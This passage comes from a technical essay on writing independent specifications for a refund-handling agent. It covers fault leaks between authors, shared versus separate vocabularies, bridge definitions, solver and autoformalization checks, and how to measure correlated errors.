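It therefore seems best to leave the order of calculation open while the authors write, and to fix it after the reviewer has seen how their specifications differ. The organiser can then ask the company one question about rounding and another about exchange rates. If the accounting system already stores every refund in dollars, rounded to the cent, the company will probably want the agent to use those figures, and the two refunds in the example will need a manager's approval.

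## Keeping authors independent under a shared vocabulary

The two authors will have questions as they write, on matters such as rounding and exchange rates. If the organiser sends both authors the same answer, that answer will influence both specifications. The UCLA group developed rules for handling questions in N-version programming, and an organiser can adapt many of these rules to specifications.

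### The UCLA protocol

The rules aim to prevent what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", which are links through which several teams can pick up related mistakes. Conversations and emails between teams are obvious examples. He also includes flaws in the teams' common training or manuals, and a faulty compiler that they all use. The protocol, which the group developed over five experiments, works like this:

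1. **Isolate the teams.** Programming teams may not communicate with each other directly. If the organisers discover a new kind of leak, they add a rule against it.
2. **Appoint a coordinating team.** This team prepares the final specification and the test data, explains the rules, and gives the programmers everything they need.
3. **Take questions in writing.** All messages between the coordinators and the programmers follow a standard written format. Avizienis found email the most effective medium.
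4. **Choose who gets each answer.** The coordinators evaluate the question, with help from experts, and reply either to the team that asked or to every team.
5. **Review and test the work.** The coordinators hold formal reviews, keep the teams in step, and run acceptance tests on every program.
6. **Keep every message.** If two programs later turn out to have related faults, the coordinators can search the messages for a leak.

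Suppose both refund specifications wrongly accept an assistant's click as a manager's approval. The messages might show that B asked what counts as approval, and that the organiser told both authors "a click in the refund system". Without the messages, the two authors would seem to have made the same mistake independently. However, the messages only help once someone has found the mistake another way, because comparing the specifications shows no difference.

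*A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) reprints a similar protocol that John Knight and John Kelly drafted for the NASA experiment in 1985. The two proposed three opening presentations at which nobody could ask questions, though they admitted that this "seems a little extreme". After that, programmers would send questions by email, and the organisers would log everything and announce any specification change to all the universities.

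Knight and Kelly were less sure what to do about the students' different backgrounds. They considered giving everyone the same textbook and a day or two of training, which could create the kind of leak that Avizienis warned about. The alternative was to assume that differences in ability would make the programs more diverse.

### Who should get an answer

Every answer sent to both authors adds to what they share. Like a cross-check point, it can also pass on an idea. If B asks whether the limit applies to each order, answering both authors will make A think of split refunds too.

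The earlier calculation for definitions left out a third option, which is to answer only the author who asked. With the same error rates, *p* = 0.2 for an author's guess and *q* = 0.01 for the organiser's answer, and independent errors, the results are:

| Who gets the answer | Both authors are wrong | The authors differ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither author | *p*² = 0.04 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.32 |
| Only the author who asked | *pq* = 0.002 | *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = 0.206 |
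| Both authors | *q* = 0.01 | 0 |

Answering only the author who asked leaves the fewest common errors, because the other author's guess acts as a check on the answer. But compared with telling both authors, it avoids only 0.008 common errors per question and adds 0.206 differences, so the reviewer has to examine about 26 more differences for each common error avoided.

If the organiser is only guessing, and *q* is also 0.2, the check creates far fewer differences for each common error it avoids. A private answer then avoids 0.16 common errors per question and creates 0.32 differences, or two per error avoided. It therefore makes sense to send both authors any answer the company has confirmed, and to keep a guess from at least one of them.

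The case for telling everyone is stronger in N-version programming, because the programs have to do the same job, and a vote among them is of little use if they follow different rules.

The number of questions also matters. If the organiser sends 150 answers to both authors and each answer is wrong with probability 0.01, both authors will receive 1.5 wrong answers on average. With 11 questions, the average is only 0.11.

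### Better text or better isolation

Bishop reports that the teams in the NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, while those in the later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell asked 11. With 20 teams, the NASA coordinators had to handle about 3,000 questions. Bishop uses this case to show how a poor initial specification can overload a coordinator.

The experiment with six programming languages was the first to use the full UCLA method. Bishop reports that only two of its 93 faults were common faults from the specification. (The counts in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics add up to 87 faults, not 93.) He attributes these two to illegible text and a failure to respond to a change in the specification. The group then revised its method to prevent both problems. In the Iowa and Rockwell experiment that followed, nobody found any faults from the specification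 after acceptance testing.

Better isolation probably explains little of this improvement. Illegible text and a missed correction can cause shared faults even if the teams have no contact. Earlier experiments, including Knight and Leveson's, also kept their programmers apart and still found shared faults.

A better common text is a more plausible explanation. Under the UCLA method, the coordinators send each correction to every team and check that the team has acted on it. Bishop thinks this removes faults from the specification earlier. The Iowa programmers also asked few questions, which suggests that they started with a clearer text. However, programmers may also ask few questions because the text leaves them little to decide, which was Knight and Leveson's complaint about the UCLA specification.

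The heavier testing in the Iowa and Rockwell experiment is a third possible explanation. Its programs had about 0.5 faults per thousand lines of code after one acceptance test and 0.05 after two, compared with about 3 in Knight and Leveson's programs and 1 in NASA's. None of these experiments varied the text, the isolation and the testing separately.

Passing the tests may also be weaker evidence that a program is correct than it seems. Under the UCLA protocol, the same team prepares the specification and the test data, so if that team misunderstands a requirement, its tests may accept programs that contain the same misunderstanding.

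### Boeing's separate teams

The primary flight computers on Boeing's 777 airliner calculate how far to move the panels on the wings and tail. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that Boeing first assigned three separate teams at the supplier GEC-Avionics to write the software. An unnamed source close to the supplier said the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specifications. The questions slowed the work until Boeing decided to have one team write a single program for all three computers.

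The newspaper's source complained about delay, not about lost independence. The claim that independence was lost concerns an earlier Boeing project, the 7J7. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) make it in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, citing a 1988 article by Boeing's Yeh. They say the separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their independence was "irreparably compromised".

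The two sources disagree about the 777. Each of its flight computers contains three "lanes" with different processors, and Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for each lane. They add that most of the diversity came from the processors and compilers. The 777 is therefore weak evidence that questions destroy independence. The 7J7 is better evidence, although the account is second-hand and includes no count of questions or shared faults.

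### Several models and one set of variables

An organiser can easily isolate language models by running each one in a separate session. But the models may have learned from much of the same text, and restricting messages between them can't undo that. Programs written by different models often fail in the same cases, so their specifications may share mistakes too.

A shared vocabulary makes it possible to compare the models' work automatically. Without one, the models may give the same quantity different names. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) prints four formal versions of one question about Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar, in which the quantity for Genghis Khan is called "relation_count_G", "GC", "people_genghis" and "KN".

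If the names are the same, a solver can compare the two rules. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical formulas true. Here, it looks for a case that satisfies one rule but not the other. If no such case exists, the rules are equivalent. For example, "if the amount is 500 or more, the refund has approval" is equivalent to "if the refund has no approval, the amount is below 500". If one author writes "more than 500" instead of "500 or more", the solver can return an unapproved refund of exactly 500 dollars. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes this kind of check for two formulas over the same signature.

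Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which works in a similar way and compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service first extracts rules and variables from the policy document and gives each variable a name, a type and a description. When a customer asks a question, several models independently translate the question and the chatbot's answer into those variables. For example, "I'm a full-time employee and I've been here for 18 months" becomes isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18.

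The service then calculates the share of models whose translations are equivalent. If four of five agree, the score is 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.9. When agreement is too low, the user sees up to two competing interpretations and example situations where they differ.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99 percent accuracy at detecting correct responses. That figure does not measure how often the models agree on a wrong translation. The models also translate only the conversation, while the rules come from the earlier extraction, so complete agreement among the models will not reveal a wrong rule.

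In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) applied repeated translation to the rules themselves. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, write ten formulas for each of 64 safety requirements for Amazon Web Services (AWS). All the formulas used a vocabulary that software had generated from AWS's descriptions of its resources. For 44 of the requirements, a solver found all ten formulas equivalent. The published accuracy figures cover only the other 20, so they do not show how often ten equivalent formulas were all wrong.

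In those 20 cases, the researchers checked the formulas against the behaviour of real deployments. In five cases, a formula chosen from the largest group of equivalent ones was unsafe, meaning it allowed a violation. One requirement was that every method (an operation that a web service offers) must have logging enabled. Four of the ten formulas accepted a service with no methods, since it had no method without logging. Three others required at least one method, and logging for every method. AWS treats a service with no logging as a violation, so the group of three was right.

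Researchers often measure this kind of disagreement with semantic entropy, −Σ *P* log *P*, where *P* is the share of translations in each group. In the logging example, the groups contain four, three, two and one formulas, and the entropy is about 1.85 bits. If all ten formulas are equivalent, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong.

Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, found that the largest group of translations becomes less reliable as entropy rises. When any of a model's ten translations was correct, though, it was usually in one of the two largest groups, so a reviewer should look at both.

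Asking for variety also has limits. In a second study, Acar and Goldweber asked the model for ten distinct formulas in a single prompt. The share of requirements with some disagreement rose from 31 to 86 percent, but they had also removed the background briefings and added altered requirements. They then examined 13 choices that a model had flagged as suspicious. In 10 of them, none of the candidate formulas was strong enough to guarantee the requirement.

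The researchers warn that a single misreading can affect every part of their system, because the same model writes the formulas, answers questions about them and flags suspicious choices. In the first study, the model that wrote the formulas and the model that judged them also received the same background briefing, written by another AI agent. Avizienis would probably have called this a fault leak.

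### What a fixed set of variables hides

Some mistakes are unavoidable with a given vocabulary. Let *v*(*s*) be the list of each term's value in situation *s*. If *v*(*s*) = *v*(*t*), every rule written in those terms must treat *s* and *t* alike. Under the two-name signature for refunds, the first and second unapproved 300-dollar payments on an order have the same values, so no number of authors can write a rule that allows one and holds the other.

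AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example, in which a student claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is fake, the check may find the claim valid. The service will probably list the fake note among the parts of the text it could not translate, so a careful user can still notice the problem. But this warning depends on the word "fake" being in the text, so the service would give no such warning about split refunds if an instruction never mentioned them.

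A variable can also have the wrong description. AWS's example describes tenureMonths as the number of months for which someone has been "continuously employed". Suppose an employee worked for 10 months, left, and has now been back for 8. If all the models follow the description, they will enter 8 with a confidence score of 1.0, even if the company counts total service and the right number is 18. A rule that requires more than 12 months would then give the wrong result.

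Even if the vocabulary allows the right rule, it may make an easier one tempting. One requirement in Acar and Goldweber's study is that virtual servers be "Nitro-based", meaning they run on a particular Amazon platform. The vocabulary represents a server's type as text. In the published example, one formula ignores the type and the other checks only that the text isn't empty, so both would accept a server that isn't Nitro-based. An author could have listed the Nitro types by name, but that takes more work and outside knowledge.

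Translating a rule twice does not reliably reveal such omissions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. Each step used a fixed vocabulary and a fresh session. The researchers caution that the two formal versions can agree even though neither is faithful to the original. The second version is based only on the English translation of the first, so it is unlikely to restore anything the first left out.

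### Adapting the protocol to specifications

The UCLA protocol says little about who should choose the terms. The following adaptation adds this. It is untested.

1. **List situations before terms.** Each author reads the instruction and describes, in plain words, the situations that the rules must cover. Neither author has seen a vocabulary yet. An author might mention a customer who splits a large refund without realising that a rule about it needs a term for the order's total.
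2. **Have a third person write the vocabulary.** If A wrote it, it would contain the terms that A's rules need, and B would start from A's view of the problem. The third person goes through both lists and looks for two situations that have the same values but may need different decisions.
3. **Take objections in private.** Either author can tell the coordinator that a term is missing, misleading or too narrow. The other author does not see the objection.
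4. **Send out corrections and check them.** The coordinator sends confirmed answers to both authors and asks each to show what they changed. This guards against the missed correction in the UCLA experiment.
5. **Keep the coordinator away from the drafts.** Someone who has read A's draft may answer B's questions in a way that leads B towards A's solution.
6. **Try all the situations on both specifications.** When both authors have finished, the reviewer works through the two original lists, including any situations that the vocabulary cannot describe.

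It is safer for the coordinator and the writer of the vocabulary to be different people, because otherwise objections to a term go to the person who chose it, who may be the least likely to see its flaws. If both authors ask the same question and the company has no settled answer, the coordinator can ask two people there separately. If their answers differ, the coordinator has found an open question before either author has written a rule about it.

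If B objects that the vocabulary lacks a term, such as "order number", the coordinator can give the term to B alone. The two specifications can still be compared, because A's rules remain valid statements in the larger vocabulary. But if the coordinator changes a definition only for B, for example so that "approved" excludes clicks by assistants, the same word will mean different things in the two specifications. The coordinator should instead correct the definition for both authors or give B a new name for the narrower meaning.

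If language models are the authors, the organiser can run the first step in a session whose prompt contains no vocabulary, then give each model its own list when it starts to write. A different model, or preferably a person, should choose the terms. The organiser should also ask for objections in the prompt and allow the model to leave a rule unwritten. Otherwise, a model that must produce a formula may use the nearest available term, such as a server type that isn't empty.

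## Writing in separate vocabularies and translating afterwards

The organiser can let both authors write in their own words and have a translator connect the two vocabularies afterwards with bridge definitions, which define one author's terms using the other's. This way, neither author has to settle for the nearest term on a list.

Separate vocabularies also make it a little harder for ideas to leak between authors. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, mention this as a minor advantage of giving programming teams different notations, since concepts may be hard to translate from one notation to the other. Whoever translates the specifications afterwards faces the same difficulty.

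### Defining both terms from one record

Suppose A's text uses the term "refund amount" and B's uses "order total", by which B means everything the company has refunded on the order so far, including the current refund. The translator can define the refund amount as the order total after the refund minus the order total before it. But the translator cannot define the order total by the refund amount if A's vocabulary has no name for an order, because two refunds of 300 dollars on one order then look the same in A's terms, although the order totals are 300 and 600 dollars.

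The translator can avoid this problem by defining both terms from a common record of events. Suppose the company's payment system logs every refund with its amount, its order number and the price of the order. For a refund *r*, let *a*(*r*) be the amount, *o*(*r*) the order number and *n*(*r*) the position in the log. The bridge definitions are then:

- **Refund amount** of *r*: *a*(*r*).
- **Order total** at *r*: the sum of *a*(*e*) over every refund *e* for which *o*(*e*) = *o*(*r*) and *n*(*e*) ≤ *n*(*r*).

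Both rules are now statements about the log, and the split refund still shows up as a difference.

### How a bridge definition can go wrong

Suppose the log contains four refunds that no manager has approved. Two are for $300 each on a $600 order, one is for $700 on a $700 order, and one is for $20 on an $800 order. A's rule requires approval only for the $700 refund. B's rule requires approval whenever the order total is $500 or more, so the result depends on what the translator takes "order total" to mean. The table gives the order total for each refund under the correct definition and three wrong ones.

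| Translator's definition of "order total" | First 300 | Second 300 | 700 | 20 | Where the rules seem to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on the order so far, including this one (correct) | 300 | 600 | 700 | 20 | Second 300 |
| The amount of this refund | 300 | 300 | 700 | 20 | Nowhere |
| The price of the order | 600 | 600 | 700 | 800 | Both 300s and the 20 |
| Refunds on the order before this one | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | The 700 |

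Defining the term as "the amount of this refund" makes the two rules identical and hides the split refund. A translator could easily make this mistake after looking only at orders with a single refund, where the amount and the total are equal. Assuming that each order has at most one refund would also hide it, because the comparison would then ignore every log that contains a split refund. A bridge definition should give its term a value in every possible log and never rule a log out.

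In a shop, "order total" usually means **the price of the order**. This definition creates false alarms about the first refund of 300 dollars and the refund of 20 dollars, neither of which needs approval under B's real rule. The split refund is still on the list, but the reviewer has to pick it out from the false alarms.

**Refunds before this one** is wrong only about whether to count the current refund, but that error makes the comparison miss the split refund and raise a false alarm. The comparison suggests that B would let the agent refund 700 dollars without approval, which B never intended.

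The translator can catch some of these mistakes by writing down facts that must hold in every log. For example, B's order total includes the current refund, so it can never be smaller than the refund amount. The last definition in the table breaks this rule by giving a total of 0 for a refund of 300, but the other two wrong definitions satisfy it.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that satisfying one specification may imply satisfying the other, or there may be no implication in either direction. This suggests a related check. Here, any refund that satisfies B's rule should also satisfy A's. If a refund appears to satisfy only B's, such as the unapproved refund of 700 dollars, the translator should look at the bridge definitions before asking the authors.

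### One translator for every comparison

The translator is in effect a third author whose work nobody checks against anyone else's. If a dozen of B's rules use "order total" and the translator defines it wrongly, all twelve change meaning. Hiring more authors does not help, because comparing B's text with a third or fourth specification would rely on the same wrong definition.

Review tends to remove only the translation mistakes that create false disagreements, because the reviewer investigates each reported disagreement and corrects the bridge definition that caused it. A mistake that hides a real disagreement leaves nothing to investigate, so the mistakes that survive a careful review will mostly be ones that make the specifications look more alike than they are.

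The corrections can make this worse, because a translator trying to clear a long list of differences can make almost any of them disappear by adjusting a definition, including real ones. One precaution is to ask B what "order total" means without mentioning which difference depends on the answer, and to change the definition only if B's answer requires it.

How much this matters depends on how many real disagreements the translation hides. In the invented comparison of 10,000 situations, a complete check found 160 errors with separate vocabularies and 80 with a shared one, assuming that translation hid nothing. Separate vocabularies would still reveal more errors unless bad translation hid at least half of the 160. A single wrong definition could hide that many if most of the disagreements involved the same term.

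The log can also be too limited. If it has no customer numbers, the translator cannot express a rule about the total refunded to each customer. But unlike an author working from a fixed vocabulary, the translator will notice the gap, because B's text contains a sentence with no translation.

Two specifications can also differ in the kind of statement they make, whatever terms they use. *Not All Specifications Are Created Equal* (2024) describes the introduction of formal verification (checking programs by mathematical proof) for smart contracts, where mistakes can cost money. Experienced developers who were new to the method held three popular views of what a specification is in practice, so they wrote different types of specification. In the refund example, A might write a rule for the moment when the agent issues a refund, while B writes a condition on the accounts at the end of the day.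 If the agent issues a refund of 700 dollars at noon and a manager approves it at four, the refund breaks A's rule but satisfies B's condition. B may have meant to allow late approval, or may have thought that specifications describe only results. No bridge definition can settle which is true, so the organiser should tell both authors what kind of statement to write, even if they are free to choose their terms.

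### Checking the translation

The organiser can check a translation in several ways. The suggestions below follow from how the mistakes arise, and there is no experimental evidence here of how well they work.

**Two translators can work independently**, each writing bridge definitions for the same terms without seeing the other's. The definitions are easy to compare because both sets refer to the same log, so they need no further translation. The extra work is small because there are fewer terms than rules. However, both translators can make the same mistake. If a third of all translators would take "order total" to mean the price, two chosen at random both do so with probability 1/9 and disagree with probability 4/9.

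It also helps if both translators define B's terms without having seen A's text. A translator who has just read A's rule about single refunds may read B's rule the same way.

**Asking each author for examples.** After finishing the specification, B receives a short log and fills in the order total for each refund. A good test case is an 800-dollar order with two 300-dollar refunds. For the second refund, B will write 600. The wrong definitions in the table give 300, 800 and 300, so this example distinguishes the correct definition from all of them. The 600-dollar order would be a worse choice because its price equals the correct total after the second refund.

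Examples rule out only the readings they test. This one doesn't show whether the total should include a refund that the customer's bank rejected. B may never have thought about that, in which case the question has exposed a gap in B's specification.

In **back-translation**, a second translator who has not seen B's text turns the translated rule back into ordinary English, and B reads the result. If the first translator took "order total" to mean the amount of the refund, B will see a rule that no longer mentions orders, and if they took it to mean the price, B will see a rule about expensive orders. B is less likely to notice that "the refunds already made on this order" leaves out the current refund.

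In Amrollahi and colleagues' round-trip translation of Texas traffic and wildlife rules, the second formal version was unlikely to restore anything the first had lost. Having B read the English version reduces this problem because B knows what the rule was supposed to do, but it doesn't help with anything B forgot in the first place.

The authors could also write the bridge definitions for their own terms. This takes little effort and removes the risk that somebody else misreads the terms. But an author who sees the log after finishing may be tempted to improve a rule while defining its terms, so the organiser should keep a copy of the original text and treat any such change as a correction to that text.

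### Three languages and one writer

Few experiments have used more than one specification, and most of those were designed to produce better programs, not to find mistakes in the specifications. In 1983 John Kelly and Avizienis reported an experiment in which programmers worked from three specifications of the same task, one each in OBJ (a formal algebraic language), PDL (a semi-formal language for designing programs), and English.

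According to Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics, the experiment produced 18 programs and ran them on 100 inputs. The average program failed on 27 percent of the inputs, and groups of three failed on 20 percent. Voting can't do much better with programs that fail so often. Even if three programs each failed independently on 27 percent of inputs, two or more of them would fail together on about 18 percent. Knight and Leveson add that the inputs were not random and may have been chosen to test difficult cases. Nobody tested whether the failures were independent, though Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults.

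Knight and Leveson object that one person wrote all three specifications, so their independence "was syntactic only". A requirement the person misunderstood could be wrong in all three languages. If the same person wrote the refund rule in OBJ, PDL and English without thinking of split refunds, even a perfect translation would produce three rules about single refunds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a second author would catch. It might still have shown whether a change of notation helps one author notice mistakes, but the failure rates of the finished programs don't measure that.

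### Two specifications from one requirement

The Project on Diverse Software, the reactor-protection project described at the beginning, used two specifications for its three teams. In *PODS*, Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986) explain that they wanted to simulate a normal development process, evaluate diverse software and a specification language called X-SPEX, and compare high-level with low-level programming languages.

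Bishop reports that the teams had experienced programmers and good quality control, and that comparing the finished programs revealed no faults in their design. Of the seven faults that came from the requirements, five appeared in one program each and two appeared in two programs, making nine occurrences. If one program had a fault, the probability that a random one of the other two had the same fault was 2/9, or about 22 percent. Comparing just two of the programs would have exposed, on average, between four and five of the seven faults.

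These numbers are small, and the 22 percent is probably too low. The project found the faults by comparing the three programs with one another, so it could not have detected a requirement that all three teams had misread in the same way.

The two specifications also had a common source, because all three programs had to meet the same requirement. Two authors who receive the same instruction about refunds are in the same position. Defects in the requirement still reached the programs, but the teams interpreted most of them differently, so comparing the programs exposed those defects. The counts alone don't show how much of this was due to the second specification, since three teams working from a single specification might also have interpreted it differently.

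Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about this project and the one by Kelly and Avizienis. Combining different specification languages with separate development seems to have made some faults tolerable, but they see no clear reason to expect the languages to add much to what separate development achieves on its own.

### Comparing specifications before anyone writes a program

Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues (1981), in *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software*, came closer to the comparison an organiser would want. They independently developed two sets of specifications for a pilot program with typical features of nuclear safety software. They checked the specifications for consistency, integrity and agreement with the functional requirements, then compared the two sets. They designed, wrote and tested two programs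 only after this comparison.

They made the comparison by symbolic execution, which follows a specification using symbols in place of particular numbers. For each possible path, it records the condition for taking the path and the result. In outline, such a comparison of the refund rules would work as follows. Let *x* be the amount of an unapproved refund and *y* the sum of earlier refunds on the same order. A's rule has one path for *x* < 500 and another for *x* ≥ 500, and B's has one for *x* + *y* < 500 and another for *x* + *y* ≥ 500. Together they give four combinations:

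| Condition in A's rule | Condition in B's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x* < 500 | *x* + *y* < 500 | Both allow the refund |
| *x* < 500 | *x* + *y* ≥ 500 | A allows it and B requires approval |
| *x* ≥ 500 | *x* + *y* < 500 | Impossible, because *y* is never negative |
| *x* ≥ 500 | *x* + *y* ≥ 500 | Both require approval |

The second row covers every split refund, whereas running both rules on sample refunds might miss them all. But the method still needs a bridge definition, because somebody has to know that B's order total is *x* + *y*. If the translator writes *x* instead, the second row disappears.

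Knight and Leveson say that this approach let the researchers find and repair faults in the specifications before the next stage began. This is the clearest evidence that comparing two independent specifications can work. However, the researchers assumed that their two programs were independent without testing this. According to Knight and Leveson, the researchers treated the programs as correct whenever the outputs agreed and made no separate check, so they might have missed an error that both programs shared.

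### How a specification language influences its readers

The notation of a specification can influence people who only read it. *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity* (McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly, 1992) examined nine versions of a communication protocol that programmers had written from specifications in three formal languages. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written from one of the specifications tended to share details that programs from the others lacked. The specifications were equivalent, and the investigators could not identify a direct cause.

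Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence anecdotal, but stronger than what the earlier experiments provide. The shared details were features of the programs and not necessarily mistakes. But if programmers who read the same notation make similar choices without knowing why, two authors who receive the same vocabulary may do so too. This inference applies evidence about languages and programs to lists of terms and specifications.

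Assigning people different languages doesn't always make them think differently. Littlewood and Strigini mention an experiment in which programmers had to write a control program in Prolog, a language based on logic. The programmers ended up using it to imitate an ordinary programming language, which gives the computer one instruction after another. Littlewood and Strigini think this probably made the program less reliable without making it much more diverse. An author who has to use an unfamiliar vocabulary might likewise think in familiar terms and then translate them, perhaps badly. This is a reason to let authors choose their own terms instead of giving each a different list.

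### Bishop's doubt and Avizienis's hope

Bishop thinks that in practice a project would use a single good specification method unless someone could show that the diverse specifications were mathematically equivalent. Avizienis had higher hopes for the dependability of two independent specifications in different formal languages.

The experiments give Bishop some support. In the Project on Diverse Software, two of the three programs shared a fault on two occasions, despite the two specifications. He also reports that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous specifications, a benefit that a single author can get.

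Goel and Sahoo (1991) obtained a similar result for an anti-missile system. Two programmers wrote C programs from a specification in Z, a formal notation, and others wrote three Ada programs from a specification in informal English. The comparison suggested an advantage for the formal specification, and the programs written from it avoided several errors known from earlier experiments. But the two groups also used different programming languages, and five programs are too few to separate the effect of the language from that of the specification.

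If the two specifications use different terms, the proof of equivalence that Bishop demands depends on the bridge definitions. A translator who defines "order total" as the amount of the current refund could prove, without any error of logic, that A's and B's rules are equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini add that the designers must first state what they mean by equivalence, which can range from identical outputs to broad consistency with the system's goals. For the refund agent, an organiser might require the same decision about every refund but not the same wording in messages to customers.

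Ramamoorthy and colleagues provide the best support for Avizienis, since their comparison revealed faults before any program existed. But they used one formal language where he wanted two, and finding some faults is a weaker result than the dependability he predicted. Kelly and Avizienis used different languages but only one writer. The evidence therefore supports using a second specification to find mistakes, but not assuming that two specifications are reliable once they agree.

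Littlewood and Strigini also note that people generally find it much harder and more costly to keep several specifications equivalent as they change than to maintain one. With separate vocabularies, the bridge definitions have to change too. If the company decides that an order total should leave out refunded delivery charges, someone has to correct B's text, its bridge definition and perhaps A's rule. An engineer who runs several programs side by side may have to accept this extra work. An organiser who only wants to find mistakes can resolve the differences, maintain one corrected text, and store the other with its bridge definitions in case a later change calls for another comparison.

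## Sorting the disagreements and testing what agreement is worth

A comparison gives the reviewer a list of situations that the two specifications seem to treat differently. The authors can help separate the real disagreements from the translation artifacts, because they know what they meant. But they may answer differently if they learn what is in dispute, so the reviewer should ask in a fixed way:

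1. **Describe the situation in plain words.** For example: "A customer has already had 300 dollars back on an order. The agent is about to pay back another 300 dollars on the same order, and nobody has asked a manager." This avoids "order total" and other terms that the translator may have misunderstood.
2. **Ask each author separately.** May the agent make the payment? The author can also answer that the instruction doesn't settle it. Neither author sees the other's answer, their own specification or the result of the comparison.
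3. **Include some situations on which the specifications agree.** Otherwise the authors will know that every question marks a dispute.
4. **Compare the answers with the formal results.** The formal result is what each specification implies for the situation after any translation.

| The authors' verdicts | The formal results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A allows, B requires approval | A allows, B requires approval | A real disagreement |
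| Both allow | A allows, B requires approval | An artifact, or a slip in B's writing |
| A requires approval, B allows | A allows, B requires approval | More than one mistake in the texts or the translation |
| Both require approval | Both allow | The same slip in both texts, or a term with the wrong meaning |

If the disagreement is real, the reviewer sends the plain description to the company without saying which author gave which verdict. The reviewer should also examine both texts, even if one author seems obviously right.

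Bishop gives some evidence for this. When researchers compared the programs from the Project on Diverse Software again, they analysed all three whenever any differed, and found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted only faults identified by a majority vote, and found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one. Bishop thinks this may partly explain the gap, as may the first group's retesting of its programs after each repair, which can expose faults that earlier ones had hidden.

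### Telling an artifact from a slip

Suppose both authors would let the agent refund 20 dollars on an 800-dollar order, but the comparison reports that B's rule requires approval. The reviewer can show B the original sentence instead of the translation and ask B to work out the result by hand. If B reads "order total" as the refunds so far, the total is 20 dollars and the rule requires no approval. This matches B's verdict, so the translation is wrong and the reported difference is an artifact of it.

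Suppose B wrote "more than 500" but meant "500 or more". Both authors say that a refund of exactly 500 dollars needs approval, but B's sentence allows it without approval. This slip counts as a real disagreement because the specifications treat that refund differently, even though the authors agree. A reviewer who dismissed it as an artifact would leave the mistake in B's text. If B can read the sentence either way, it is ambiguous and B should rewrite it.

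An author may also change their mind. A's rule covers only single refunds, but the question may make A think of split refunds and say that the second 300-dollar payment needs approval. This looks like a slip because A's verdict doesn't match A's text. The reviewer should still ask the company whether the limit applies to each order. Otherwise, two authors will have settled the question without anyone confirming the answer.

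### Grouping the differences

The invented comparison with separate vocabularies produced 600 artifacts and 160 real disagreements. Suppose the artifacts come from six wrong bridge definitions, each responsible for 100. A reviewer who checks every item needs 760 checks. If the reviewer instead corrects each definition as soon as an artifact exposes it, then reruns the comparison, each correction removes 100 artifacts. The artifacts then take six checks, and the whole list takes 166.

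A reviewer with time for 200 checks would then find all 160 errors, instead of the roughly 42 calculated earlier. The number of checks may fall further if the real disagreements also have common causes. If they come from 40 mistakes that each affect four situations, and someone repairs each mistake when it is found, 46 checks are enough.

To find these groups, the reviewer can sort the differences by the terms that decide the result. If 112 differences all depend on "order total", that definition is the obvious place to start. Dismissing the whole group after a few checks is risky, however. If 100 of the 112 are artifacts and 12 are real disagreements about split refunds, two differences picked at random will both be artifacts about 80 percent of the time. Correcting the definition and rerunning the comparison is safer, because the 12 real disagreements will stay on the list.

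A correction can also remove too much, as when a translator adjusts a definition until the differences disappear. After each correction, the reviewer can pick one difference that disappeared and check that the authors' verdicts on it agree. With six corrections, this brings the total to 172 checks.

The experiment with AI agents shows how concentrated differences can be. Ron and colleagues first sorted the failures by which of the fifteen conditions was wrong, then read the code. Most of the faulty programs got one or both of two conditions wrong, and both conditions involve fitting three points inside a circle. In each of the three programming languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. The whole experiment had only 429 such inputs, so at least 399 must have been common to all three languages. Anyone checking these inputs one by one would probably have found the same mistake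 hundreds of times.

Sorting by term can also separate differences that share a cause. Nogueira and colleagues found that one misconception can produce many patterns of failure. An author who assumes that each customer has only one account may get the refund limit, the discount limit and the fraud check wrong, even though these rules may have no terms in common. When the reviewer finds a real disagreement, it helps to ask what the author assumed and which other rules depend on that assumption.

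### Measuring how closely errors are related

After the reviewer has sorted every difference, the specifications still agree on thousands of situations. How much this agreement is worth depends on how often the authors make the same mistakes. Bishop describes a measure of this called the dependency factor:

D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

D is 1 if the authors' errors are independent, more than 1 if they coincide more often than expected by chance, and less than 1 if they coincide less often. In the invented comparison, each author is wrong in 100 of 10,000 situations, so one shared error is expected by chance. With 20 shared errors, D is 0.002/(0.01 × 0.01) = 20, and with 60 shared errors, D is 60.

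| | Common errors | D | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Separate vocabularies | 20 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Shared vocabulary | 60 | 60 | 0.6% |

A single author is wrong 1 percent of the time. If errors were independent, agreement between two authors would make a wrong result about a hundred times less likely. With the shared vocabulary in this example, agreement reduces the risk by less than half.

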